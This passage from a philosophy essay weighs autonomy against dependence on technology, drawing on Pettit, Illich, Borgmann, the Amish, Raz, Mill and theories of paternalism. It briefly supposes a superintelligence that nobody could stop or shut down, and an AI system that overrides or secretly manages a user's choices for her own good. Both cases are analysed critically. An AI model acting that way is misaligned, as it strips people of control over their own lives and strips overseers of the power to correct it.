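Sparrow's further claim, that this loss of freedom is a reason to halt research, is less secure. Children live under their parents' power, and most are far better off in a family than outside one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children's rights improved their position by reducing that power without abolishing it. Sparrow accepts that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, and insists only that they recognise this as a threat. If a superintelligence could end most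 severe pain, people in agony might accept its rule. They would give up more than children do, however, because children grow up and leave their parents' control.

### A system with no will of its own

One reply is that a system bound to human wishes has no will of its own to impose, like an official who carries out what people decide and makes no policy. Sparrow answers that a machine that never wants to harm people could still do so if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. He concedes that people could keep their freedom if the machine's design made it impossible for it to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he questions whether a machine with such fixed desires would really be an agent. He also fears that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

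The example of Andrea and Bob shows that the reply is only partly right. Bob's power is harmless because Andrea gave him his instructions and can change them by tomorrow. Caring about her sobriety would not be enough, nor would following a rule about her drinking that she could never revise. Similarly, a system does not dominate a person if it acts on her instructions and stops when she withdraws them, but it may well dominate her if it acts on a permanent description of what is good for her, even one that was accurate when she approved it.

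The reply also leaves open whose wishes the system follows. People want different things, and a machine that perfectly carried out its owner's wishes would give that owner power over everyone else. If the machine has no will, it cannot itself dominate anyone, since on Pettit's theory only an agent aware of its own power can dominate. But the people who can rewrite its instructions can dominate others through it, as a manufacturer could through a drug pump. So even if the reply is right about the machine, its users also need some control over the people who operate it.

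### A power that people can contest

Pettit himself gives the other reply. A state can tax, imprison and conscript its citizens, but he thinks it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does. For this, officials must give public reasons for their decisions, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies must hear the objections. Lovett and Pettit argue that citizens must also be able to resist a government that ignores them. A defender of friendly AI could propose the same arrangements for a powerful system.

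Sparrow accepts this standard but does not believe that a superintelligence could meet it. Even if the system explained its decisions well and invited objections every day, people would be petitioning a master if it alone decided which objections to accept. Somebody else would have to be able to overrule it or shut it down, so the reply fails if the system could defeat any such attempt.

The reply succeeds for less powerful systems. If a hospital uses software to allocate operations, patients can appeal to a panel of doctors, who can reverse the decision or replace the software. The software can therefore rank patients better than the doctors do without dominating anyone. But the panel has to keep its knowledge and authority, and it could lose both through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Sparrow's argument is therefore sound for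 a machine that nobody could stop, and it is also a reason to make sure that people can always stop the machines they can stop now.

### The verdict on the fourth arrangement

Unlike the kindly master, who only has the power to interfere, the system that chooses the teacher's work and companions does interfere. Both choices are among the basic liberties, she was capable of making them herself, and objecting does not let her overrule the system on either. She is therefore dominated. The system dominates her if it is an agent in its own right, and a firm dominates her if it can change the system's aims at will.

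Its good record may make her life better, but it does not change this verdict. Her agreement when she looks back a year later does not change it either, since Pettit holds that interference can reduce a person's freedom even when she welcomes it. Her agreement at the start would matter only if she could withdraw it.

A right to dismiss the system would change her position, provided that it took effect soon and nobody could punish her for using it. She might give the system authority over her timetable for one term, on terms that let her end it with a week's notice, which an outside arbitrator would enforce if the company refused. She could then follow its advice for years without being dominated, much as Andrea leaves the key with Bob. The right would have to be usable in practice, so her school would still need a place for her in the classroom, and she would need to know how to reach the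 old friend she had lost touch with.

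## How convenience can reshape a way of life

A right to dismiss the system would help the teacher less if everyone around her relied on a similar one. Suppose her school starts changing its timetable overnight, because her colleagues' systems can read the notice and rearrange their plans before breakfast. Parents start writing at midnight and expecting an answer by seven. Nobody would punish her for cancelling her system, but she could no longer keep up with her job without it. Nobody planned this, and it need not involve domination, since there may be no one who can interfere with her at will.

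### Radical monopoly

Illich feared that medicine was weakening people's ability to bear pain, and he had a more general theory of how this happens. *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) calls it radical monopoly. A radical monopoly belongs to a type of product rather than to a company. Ford could lose every customer to its rivals and people would still need a car. *Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973) says that an industry has a radical monopoly when its product becomes the dominant means of satisfying a need that people used to meet by their own efforts.

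Cars become hard to live without because they change where things are. Once most patients can drive, a clinic can move further away than a parent can carry a sick child, and doctors stop visiting people at home. Motorways cut neighbours off from each other and farmers from their fields. Someone who has never owned a car can walk as far as before, but fewer of the places she needs are within walking distance. Illich concluded that fast vehicles create distances that only they can shrink.

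Shoes are his clearest example of how little planning this takes. Many people in Latin America went barefoot or wore sandals made by local craftsmen, and got around well. Then schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn away barefoot people, because teachers and party officials took bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress. People now had to buy shoes, though the shoe industry and the officials had not conspired to force them to.

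Illich did not think a change of ownership would help. He imagined free, fast public transport for everyone, with no priority for doctors or presidents, and thought the passengers would all be equally unable to manage without it. He objected to the loss of what he called autonomous action. An essay in the journal Ill Will warns that this phrase can sound too individualistic. Illich meant activity that people start themselves, alone or together, rather than activity that a supplier needs from them. His ideal, conviviality, was "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence", so neighbours who build a path together are acting autonomously in his sense.

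Illich accepted motor vehicles, including for "the sick, the lame, the old, and the just plain lazy", provided they stayed slow enough to leave room for people on foot and on bicycles. He thought the trouble began when vehicles passed about 15 miles an hour, and suggested that a good transport system might have a top speed of 25. This threshold is the weakest part of the theory. Illich admitted there was little research on how vehicles affect people's time, and he offered no measurements from places above and below it. He also counted the loss when a clinic moved away but not the better treatment it might offer, since a clinic that serves a whole district can employ a surgeon. A radical monopoly may therefore leave many people better off, but it still takes away the alternative, which matters most to those who cannot use or afford the new product.

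### The true speed of a car

Illich tried to show that cars leave even drivers worse off. He wrote that the typical American man spends more than 1,600 hours a year on his car to travel 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. Those hours include driving, sitting in traffic, looking for parking, and working to pay for the car, fuel, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. They exclude time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages.

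Illich gave no source for these figures and did not divide the hours between the road and the job, but a rough calculation can test whether they are plausible. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles take 300 hours, leaving 1,300 hours of work to pay for the car, or 65 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. Even if traffic and parking doubled the time in the car to 600 hours, the man would still have to spend half his pay on it. Few households could live on what was left. If the car took a fifth of his pay instead, the total would fall to between 700 and 1,000 hours, and his speed would rise to between 7.5 and 11 miles an hour, which is faster than walking and close to the speed of a bicycle.

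The general rule is simple. If a car averages *v* miles an hour and costs *c* dollars a mile, and its driver takes home *w* dollars an hour, each mile uses 1/*v* hours of travel and *c*/*w* hours of work. The true speed is therefore

1 / (1/*v* + *c*/*w*).

A hypothetical car averages 30 miles an hour and costs 60 cents a mile. Counting the time spent earning that money, a driver who takes home 10 dollars an hour has a true speed of about 11 miles an hour, while one who takes home 40 dollars has a true speed of about 21. If a new road doubled the car's average speed at no extra cost, the poorer driver would gain little more than 2 miles an hour and the richer one 11. However fast the car went, the poorer driver's true speed could never exceed 17 miles an hour, because by then almost all of the time would be work. Illich's single figure for a typical man doesn't show how heavily the result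 depends on wages and prices. It also ignores passengers, who can share the cost of a trip.

Illich's colleague Jean-Pierre Dupuy did the calculation more carefully in an appendix to the French edition, Illich (1975), *Énergie et équité*. He used French data for 1967, counted the cost of bicycles in the same way, and compared people in different jobs. These are some of his results, in kilometres an hour.

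| Traveller | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV | Simca 1301 | Citroën DS 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm labourer, rural district | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Dupuy's figures support Illich's claim about inequality better than his claim about walking pace. Only a farm labourer with an expensive car would have done better to walk. But no car beat the bicycle, and the less people earned, the more they lost by driving.

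When Dupuy and a co-author published such figures in *Le Monde* in 1974, many readers replied that the sums must be wrong, because their cars saved them a great deal of time every day. Dupuy answered that the readers were right about their own journeys. The calculation treats an hour of work and an hour of travel as interchangeable, but a commuter usually cannot swap one for the other. In his illustration, a driver gives up four hours a day, three and a half earning the money to pay for the car and half an hour driving. A cyclist making the same trips would give up only three and a half hours, but would spend three of them on the road. Dupuy thought no one would tolerate that, so people would have refused to live so far from work. The car makes the distance bearable because most of the time it takes up is spent at work, where it is harder to notice.

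He blamed sprawling towns on land prices, the size of firms and where they chose to build, and held that cars removed limits on sprawl but did not create it. This modest version of the argument is the most convincing. Even if each driver is right to buy a car, their combined choices can lead to longer journeys and fewer places that anyone can reach without one. The calculation does not measure how many of those journeys people are glad to make, since it counts a drive to the sea as a loss, just like a drive to the office.

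### The hearth and the heating system

Radical monopoly makes people buy something they could once do without. Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher who taught in Montana, was more concerned with what people lose when a product gives them exactly what they want. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) begins with the promise that technology would free people from misery and toil and enrich their lives. He thought technology keeps this promise by making goods available, meaning that people can have them at once, everywhere, safely and easily. Warmth was not available in this sense in Montana a century earlier. Someone had to fell trees and saw and split the logs, then light a fire every morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the fire could burn the house down.

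A wood stove gave a family more than warmth. They gathered around it, and its heat marked the start of the day. In Borgmann's description, each of them also had a task: the mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full, and the father cut the wood. They learned skills from one another and felt the seasons change through their work. Borgmann calls an object like the stove a "thing", meaning that people can't use it without engaging with the surroundings and relationships that go with it.

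Central heating, which supplies only warmth, is what Borgmann calls a device. He divides a device into the commodity, which is what it provides (here, warmth), and the machinery, which is everything that produces the commodity. Because users care only about the commodity, an engineer can replace a coal furnace with a gas one, or the spring in a watch with a quartz crystal, and the owner goes on using the device as before. Since the machinery matters only for what it produces, designers make it smaller, quieter and easier to ignore. Eventually the user needs no skill to run it and often could not repair it. Borgmann calls this pattern of hidden machinery and effortless goods the device paradigm.

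The memoir of George Sturt, one of the last English wheelwrights, gave Borgmann a record of what disappears. Sturt's shop fitted each wagon to a particular farm's soil, the slope of its hills and its owner's temperament, sometimes to a sixteenth of an inch. He knew the woods because he chose his own timber there. When machines came into the shop, the products became more reliable and the men's wages rose. But Sturt noticed that his friends had become "hands", and he thought no wage could make up for the loss of the satisfaction the men had taken in handling wood and iron.

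Nobody in these examples decides to give up skill or company. A family installs central heating to keep warm. Its members can then spend the evening in separate rooms, and after a few winters they may see much less of each other without having chosen to. In the terms used for dependence, they still direct the heating and could notice at once if it failed, but they might not notice the change in the household.

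### Cholera and the family meal

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, Borgmann distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as cooking a meal for friends and eating it with them. He admired technology for relieving the bad ones in what he called its constructive phase, from about 1850 to 1950, when it gave people sanitation, medicine and protection from cold. He thought it went wrong afterwards, when people who already had these necessities looked to technology for the rest of a good life. People with clean water, for example, hardly needed flavoured water in a portable bottle.

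This distinction is more useful than a general complaint about technology. It puts the teacher's pain device clearly on the good side. It also implies that many people need more technology, and Borgmann called it a scandal that societies able to prevent hunger and disease let them continue while producing trivial goods. His dates are too neat, since medicine kept saving lives after 1950, but the distinction does not depend on them. It is hard to apply because the same product can fall on either side. For example, a ready meal may replace a family dinner, or it may be the only hot food that a man with weak hands can prepare.

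Borgmann's remedy is to protect focal practices. The Latin word *focus* means a hearth, and a focal practice gives a life a centre, as a hearth did for a house. His examples include running, playing music and reading aloud, but he returned most often to the shared meal. People who cook for each other use skill and patience, and they have to be in the same place at the same time. They may also be tired and bored for part of it. Borgmann wanted people to keep such practices at the centre of their lives and leave devices in the background, where a refrigerator or a water heater can help a great deal.

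This takes more than willpower, because surroundings affect what people do. He advised households to consider where they put the television, and governments to pay for trails, playing fields, festivals and squares where people can meet. More controversially, he favoured public support for religious celebrations.

Borgmann held that a device cannot supply a focal practice, because the practice is not a feeling. He imagined a woman who runs in the mountains near her home and is offered a job elsewhere. The employer offers to make up for the lost mountains with a simulator that reproduces the path, the smell of the pines and the wind on her face. Borgmann thought she would lose something even if she felt just as exhilarated, because she could start and stop the simulator at will and would never encounter the real mountain. Someone who cares only about how the run feels will disagree, but someone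 who runs partly to know a place, or to test herself against weather she did not choose, has reason to turn the offer down.

### Whether devices can also engage people

In *Devices of Engagement*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2002) argues that Borgmann conflates two meanings of engagement: exertion, such as chopping wood, and absorption in something worthwhile for its own sake, such as playing the piano. Devices reduce exertion, but people fetched water because they needed it, and Verbeek finds it too romantic to suppose that their lives lost meaning when they got taps. Efficient devices do not pose the same threat to focal practices, because people who run for the sake of running are not looking for a quicker way to cover the distance.

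He adds that devices often make absorption possible. Students who move house every year and live with several others can keep playing the piano because electronic pianos are light and work with headphones. Recordings let someone compare several performances of Bach without finding a pianist. A microwave can increase the work of cooking, since a cook who used to make one meal for everybody may now prepare separate portions to suit each person's taste.

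These examples show that devices and engagement can coexist, but they do less to answer the claim that devices remove occasions for engagement. The wood stove brought a family together whether or not they wanted company, while an electronic piano with headphones lets a student practise without anyone hearing. Verbeek accepts that a habit of consumption could indirectly crowd out focal practices, and doubts only that the habit is as widespread as Borgmann thinks. Settling that question would take evidence about how people spend their time, and neither philosopher offers survey data.

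In *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, Hans Achterhuis (2002), who hikes and runs himself, finds that Borgmann's own examples do not fit his theory. He agrees with Pieter Tijmes, another Dutch philosopher, that running is solitary and unlikely to revive solidarity. He adds that runners and hikers use high-technology equipment and rely on modern infrastructure. Even a family supper in the hills of Tuscany depends on industry for most of its ingredients. Achterhuis sees these activities as creative uses of technological culture rather than protests against it.

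Borgmann can accept the point about equipment, because he wanted technology to support focal practices from the background, as good running shoes do. The point about solitude is a stronger objection. Central heating took away company, among other things, and a run alone before work does not bring it back. This objection does not apply to the shared meal.

Achterhuis also objects to how Borgmann treats happiness. Borgmann had claimed that people in technologically advanced countries were no happier than people elsewhere, and that technology had therefore failed by its own standard. The philosopher Gordon Brittan replied with survey research that contradicted this, and Borgmann seemed to concede. Achterhuis argues that Borgmann should then have given up his theory, but instead saved it by treating contented television viewers as something like addicts. This is a fair criticism of anyone who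 appeals to happiness surveys only when the results support their view. But the viewers' contentment does not settle the matter either, because it may rest on adaptive preferences. Someone who has never eaten with her neighbours may not miss it. Borgmann would do better to say that skill and company are worth having even for people who would be equally happy without them, and to accept that he must then persuade those people rather than treat their contentment as a kind of addiction.

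### Who built the fire

The person who had to light the hearth saw it differently from those who only enjoyed its warmth. In Borgmann's example, the mother gets up in the cold to build the fire, and the rest of the family wakes to a warm room. He concedes that people undoubtedly often felt such work as a burden, but he does not ask which people. When he mentions servants, he says that the lord and lady of a great house never escaped effort entirely, because they had to put up with their servants' moods, insubordination and frailty. For a maid who carried coal up four flights of stairs, the anonymity of a heating system, which Borgmann counts as a loss, meant that a family could be warm without giving her orders.

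The account of the wheelwright's shop has a similar weakness. Sturt, who recalled the "kindly feeling" between employer and men, owned the business and paid their wages. His men may have agreed, but Borgmann quotes none of them. Sturt thought the higher pay a poor exchange, but it may have mattered more to a man with children to feed.

This objection shows that people did not share the hearth's value and work equally, not that the hearth had no value. The same can happen with Borgmann's remedy. A nightly dinner may be the centre of a father's life and a second shift for the mother who shops, cooks and cleans up. The distinction between disabling suffering and difficulty that a person values applies here. Cooking is a good burden for someone who cares about it and could leave it to others on some nights, but for someone who can never refuse, it is closer to the toil that technology was supposed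 to end. So a household that wants to keep the meal should first divide the work, and a dishwasher that lets the cook stay at the table may do the practice more good than harm.

Even a fair household cannot do this alone. People can eat together only if their employers let them go home at the same time, and a family that gives up its car still lives in a town built for drivers. Illich left each community to set the limits through its own political process, but few modern communities have tried.

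### How Amish communities choose

The Amish are the best-known exception. They are Christians who live mainly in the United States and whose tradition goes back to the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Europe. They consider technologies one at a time and often accept one only for certain uses, though outsiders often suppose they reject everything modern. Many communities forbid members to own cars but allow them to hire a driver or take a bus. Many keep telephones out of the house but let several families share one in a shed by the road. They commonly refuse grid electricity but run tools on batteries, solar panels or compressed air. Some communities let farmers power barn machinery with a tractor engine but require them to plough with horses.

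The Amish limit devices mostly because of what they would do to the community. A telephone in the kitchen might replace visits, and a car would let members live, work and shop far from one another. Travelling by horse keeps people who worship together living within a short drive of each other. This is close to Illich's policy of keeping motors subsidiary, because a family can get a car ride to hospital but does not depend on cars in daily life. Borgmann would recognise the concern for shared work and meals. The Amish also give religious reasons, including humility and separation from the world.

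Each local Amish congregation has its own *Ordnung*, a body of largely unwritten rules about dress, conduct and technology, and no central authority decides for all of them. When a new technology appears, a few members often start using it while the ministers and neighbours watch the effects. The congregation may then accept it, restrict it or ask the members to put it away. Ministers, who are men, take the lead, but baptised women and men both have a say when the congregation reaffirms its rules, usually twice a year before communion. Serious disagreement can delay communion. A device that one congregation allows may therefore be forbidden a few miles away, and rules change as businesses need computers or mobile phones.

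Amish teaching treats medicine differently and does not forbid modern care. Members go to doctors, have operations and take prescription drugs. At the Clinic for Special Children in Pennsylvania, which some Amish and Mennonite families helped build, doctors use genetic testing to diagnose and treat inherited disorders that are unusually common in these communities. Families who refuse to connect their house to the grid may therefore have a baby's genes tested, which is much the same distinction Borgmann draws between using technology to relieve disease and using it to supply the rest of life. The distinction is less clear in practice. Many Amish people avoid commercial health insurance and pay through savings and help from the church, so cost can delay treatment, and some prefer folk remedies or decline vaccines.

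Disagreeing with the rules can have serious consequences. Amish people choose baptism, usually as young adults, and someone who leaves before then can generally stay on good terms with the family. A baptised member who breaks the rules and will not repent may be excommunicated and shunned. In strict communities, relatives will not eat at the same table with him or accept goods from his hand, though he can return if he confesses. Shunning thus uses the shared meal, which Borgmann hoped would hold people together, as a punishment. A member who wants a forbidden machine for his workshop can sometimes move to a more lenient congregation, but he may have to leave his land and customers behind.

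The freedom of the original choice is also doubtful. Most Amish children leave school at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court upheld their parents' right to keep them out of high school on religious grounds. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. An eighteen-year-old woman with no diploma, whose family and friends all belong to the church, has fewer alternatives than Raz would think adequate. She may still have carefully considered reasons for valuing the life she is joining. But the community has more control over technology than its neighbours do partly because its members are less free to differ.

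Other communities could adopt part of the method without the penalties. The Amish usually keep a convenience from becoming indispensable by restricting it for everyone, but a town can also protect the alternative. It could keep a clinic within walking distance, or require public offices to continue accepting paper forms, while leaving residents free to drive and file online. Taxpayers who never use the clinic might reasonably complain about the cost, but residents who chose not to drive, or no longer could, would still be able to see a doctor.

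## Handing decisions to a system that judges better

Keeping an alternative open helps only those who have a reason to use it. The teacher could dismiss the system that chooses her work and company, but it is usually right, and she would often choose worse by herself. People defer to better judges every day, relying on another's judgement instead of their own in what they do or believe. Nobody thinks less of a patient for taking the dose her doctor prescribes. Yet many people who would let a machine set a dose would not let it choose a husband for them, even if it were equally reliable at both.

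### Raz's two conditions

Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous life requires abilities, options and independence, also asked how subjecting one's will to someone else's could ever be justified. His answer in *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006), which he calls the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

Raz sets two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that a person acts better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority than by judging for herself. The second, which *The Service Conception* calls the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons is more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. Raz holds that when an authority meets both conditions, the person should let its instruction replace her own judgment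 rather than weigh it as one more consideration.

### A drug dose and a marriage

Suppose a patient must choose between two doses each day, only one of which is right. She chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a system 95 per cent. Over a hundred days, she would make about twenty mistakes on her own and five if she followed the system.

Following the system except when she disagrees with it would not improve on this. With only two doses to choose from, she would always be following her own judgement, and would again make twenty mistakes. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, the two will disagree on about 23 days. The system will be right on 19 of them (0.95 × 0.20) and she on four (0.05 × 0.80). This is why Raz wants the instruction to replace her verdict. She gains by overruling the system only where she is more likely than not to be right, for example when the dose is suddenly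 ten times what it was yesterday.

*Against Deference to Authority*, which is about obeying the law, suggests that people could get the same benefit from justified habits of obedience, without treating commands as reasons to set their own judgement aside. It adds that these habits would vary widely between individuals. A patient in the habit of taking the recommended dose could still stop if the dose looked strange, although Raz's theory can also make an exception for glaring errors.

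Now suppose the same woman is choosing which of two men to marry, and the system is just as reliable at identifying the right choice, meaning the marriage she would think better after thirty years. The normal justification thesis favours following the system as much as it did with the dose. If she should still choose for herself, the reason has to come from the independence condition.

A little arithmetic shows how much it has to explain. Let *G* be how much better the right choice is than the wrong one, and *D* the value of making the choice herself. Following the system is worth 0.95*G* on average, and deciding for herself is worth 0.80*G* + *D*. She should therefore decide for herself if

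*D* > 0.15*G*.

For the dose, *D* is close to zero. For the marriage, *G* is enormous, so *D* must be very large too. Raz does not present his condition as a calculation, and someone could hold that certain decisions belong to a person however much worse off she ends up. But that position is harder to defend the worse her judgement is. If she were right only half the time, *D* would have to exceed 0.45*G*, and a woman who has left three violent husbands may reasonably care less about choosing a fourth without help.

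Spouses want to have been chosen, which is one reason to think *D* is large for a marriage. A man might be hurt to learn that his wife had no opinion of her own and married him because a system told her to. Yet many couples in arranged marriages come to love each other, often after each had a chance to refuse. So the wish to be chosen supports giving her a veto and a real part in the decision, but it does not require her to choose without help.

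Choosing a vocation gives people a different reason to decide for themselves, because they partly find out what they value by deciding. While the teacher weighs a textbook against her examination classes, she may realise how much she would miss the anxious pupils. If deciding also changes what she values, there may have been no right answer beforehand for the system to find. The 95 per cent figure would then mean very little, and the normal justification thesis would also be in doubt.

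### Mill on choosing for oneself

The best-known defence of individual choice comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In "Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual", a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he held that people should have "perfect freedom, legal and social" to act as they like when their conduct affects nobody else's interests. Others may advise them, argue with them or avoid them, but may not force them.

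In the following chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think. By the same reasoning, he would let the state require a warning label on poison but would not make every buyer get a doctor's certificate.

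In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. One is the utilitarian argument that people generally do better when others leave them to choose. Dworkin points out that this can establish only a presumption against interfering. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time could overturn that presumption, since we are assuming that it judges better than the person does.

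Mill's other argument is that free choice has a value of its own. He thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. He also compared judgement to a muscle, which grows only with use. That comparison might persuade even someone who sees no value in choice as such that people need to make some decisions, because a person who never decides anything will be helpless when she has to. But the teacher could practise by choosing her holidays and her furniture, and leave her career to the system. To explain why she should choose her career too, Mill needs the claim that a life has more value for being one's own, which he mostly asserts rather than proves.

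Mill approved of the rule, in force in England and most other countries, that a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery is void. Society leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, he argued, but this choice gives up all later use of liberty. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", he wrote. He also noted that when a person is free to leave a position, his staying is some evidence that it suits him, and that slavery removes this evidence because a slave cannot leave.

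Mill's refusal to have the law enforce the contract is more consistent with his opposition to paternalism than it can seem, because the man is still free to serve. He can obey his master for the rest of his life if he likes, but the courts won't bring him back if he leaves.

### Kinds of paternalism

Dworkin's later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, counts interfering with a person for her own good as paternalism only if she has not consented. Someone who does not know about the interference has not consented to it, even if she has never objected. If the system that plans the teacher's days turned away a visitor for her own good and never told her, its action could therefore meet this definition.

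Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice might not be voluntary or informed. Hard paternalists would sometimes overrule a choice that is both. Suppose the teacher, unable to sleep, tells the system at three in the morning to send her resignation. A soft paternalist could have it hold the letter until she has slept, then send it if she still wants to resign. A hard paternalist might have it never send the letter. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position, others may inform her or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but must then respect what she voluntarily decides.

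Hardly anyone decides with full knowledge and a calm mind, so how voluntary must a choice be? Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft view in terms of choices that are not "substantially voluntary". Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), set a higher standard for choices that were more dangerous or whose harm would be harder to undo. That is sensible, but a cautious system could use it to justify continuing to hold letters back. A fixed delay would be safer than letting the system decide when she was calm enough.

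Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with her ends. A weak paternalist corrects only her means. If she wants a secure old age and has misread the terms of a pension, he may stop her from signing. A strong paternalist thinks her ends can be mistaken too, and would stop her from giving up the pension to spend the money on travel. Even a system that is entirely soft in Feinberg's sense could still need information about her goals to distinguish a bad means from an unusual end.

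In the fourth arrangement, the system moves the teacher from teaching her classes to working on a textbook, whether or not she agrees. If she objects while fully informed and thinking clearly, the move is paternalistic in both the hard and the strong sense. If she welcomed the arrangement at the outset, it is less clear what to call the move.

### Ulysses contracts

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and stop their own ears with wax, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Philosophers and doctors call such advance commitments Ulysses contracts, after his Roman name. In the usual modern example, a patient with bipolar disorder signs a document while she is well, telling her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses. The woman who begged for limits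 on her brain stimulator wanted something similar.

The doctors can respect the protesting patient's autonomy while overriding what she wants at that moment, because they are carrying out her own plan. She knows her illness from experience and has decided which of her future wishes should count. Frankfurt would say that she has a second-order volition and has found a way to make it effective. The plan can also leave her with more freedom later, since a month in hospital may save the job and savings she would otherwise lose to mania.

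But the later self is a person too and may have learned something. If the patient refuses the drug because it damaged her kidneys last time, her doctors would be wrong to hold her to a document she signed before she knew this. So a Ulysses contract deserves respect only if it names the circumstances in which it applies, someone who does not profit from it judges whether they have arisen, and it ends when the patient's judgement returns.

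### Consent and the right to withdraw

Suppose the teacher, free of pain and thinking clearly, studies the system's record and permanently signs over her work and her company to it. Friends who tried to stop her by force would be hard paternalists, and they would have to explain why she may join an army or a convent but not do this. Her free consent is a good reason for them to leave her alone.

The teacher's consent when she signed does not make the arrangement acceptable for the rest of her life. She could not know that the system would one day let an old friendship lapse, so she never considered that decision. The defence of Ulysses contracts does not apply to her either. Odysseus gave up his freedom for an afternoon so that he could hear a song and still get home, whereas she would give up hers permanently, with no illness to guard against. Mill argued that courts should not enforce a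 contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, and for the same reason they should not hold her to this agreement if she later wants to leave. She may live under the system for as long as she chooses, provided that nobody can make her stay.

A right to withdraw would therefore make her consent count for much more, because each year she stayed would be evidence that the arrangement suited her. But this evidence is only as reliable as her ability to tell when she should leave. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains this as the ability to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy, and criticises the theory on this point. Raz's requirement is easy to meet for a drug dose, because blood tests would soon show if the system had got worse.

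Large decisions are too rare for that. Suppose the system makes one important decision for the teacher each year, and its accuracy falls without her knowledge from 95 to 75 per cent, which is worse than her own. Over ten years, a system that was still 95 per cent accurate would have about a 91 per cent chance of making no more than one mistake. The worse system would have about a 24 per cent chance of doing equally well, in which case its record would not alarm her even if she recognised every mistake. In practice she would miss some, because she would never see how the other job would have turned out.

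The right is still worth something to her. She can use it if things go badly enough for anyone to notice, and the risk of losing her as a customer gives the company a reason to keep the system working well. It protects her better from domination than from slow decline. She could strengthen it by having the agreement lapse each year unless she renewed it after a month of making her own decisions. She could also give a trusted friend access to the record and the power to suspend the system for a few weeks. This would be a Ulysses contract against her own future complacency, and the short limit would keep the friend from dominating her instead.

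None of this would help if the system could also adjust her mood, as in the fifth arrangement, because she would then happily renew every year. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to use the right at all. It has value for her only if another person, who knows what she cares about and has no stake in the system, can use it on her behalf.

### Moral deference

So far the system's mistakes have harmed only the teacher, but many of her decisions affect other people. Suppose she learns that a colleague, who is also a friend, has been altering marks to help weak pupils. She doesn't know whether she ought to report him, and the system's answer is that she should. If she accepts this with no idea why it is right, philosophers would call it moral deference. They disagree about whether it is worse than deferring about a fact.

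Alison Hills argued in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that people who defer in this way may know what is right without understanding why. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but comes to believe that eating it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills thinks that understanding matters because it lets people act for the right reasons, explain themselves to others and recognise similar cases. The teacher who reports her colleague because the system told her to could tell him only that the system was usually right.

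David Enoch argued in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) that it can be wrong not to defer. If someone knows that another person judges a certain kind of question better but acts on his own view anyway, he puts others at greater risk of being wronged by him so that he can think for himself.

Enoch's argument is powerful, and it changes how we should weigh the cases of the dose and the marriage. A woman who chooses a husband gets the value of deciding and also bears most of the risk, whereas a judge who sentences a prisoner gets whatever value there is in deciding, but the prisoner serves the extra years if the judge is wrong. The independence condition should therefore carry less weight when somebody else bears the risk. So there may be more reason to defer about how to treat other people than about which career to follow, although many people would probably assume the opposite at first.

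The argument depends on knowing who judges better. Moral verdicts can't be checked against what happens, as weather forecasts can. A system's moral record would have to rest on how often people agreed with it, and those people might share its errors. Someone with good evidence that the system judges better than she does could reasonably act on its verdict when a decision is urgent, and then try to work out the reasons. Hills's worry applies mainly to a person who never tries to work them out.

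### Questions in place of steering

A system could also help the teacher without giving her a verdict. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. People now face so many complicated choices that without AI they may become ineffective, and so lose agency. But if AI systems frame their options and recommend answers, their priorities will come less and less from themselves. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life".

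Koralus mainly criticises the nudge, a way of presenting choices that makes people more likely to pick a certain option without removing the others. For instance, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, argues that some nudging is inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus answers that many old cities took shape without a planner, and that the way choices are presented can develop without one too.

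He also objects that nudges can leave people less able to adapt. Employees who had not needed to manage their pensions had little practice at financial planning when the system changed. AI could make this worse by applying nudges to every kind of decision and fitting them to each person. If two neighbours see different warnings, they have no common experience to complain about, which makes it harder to hold the designers of the warnings to account.

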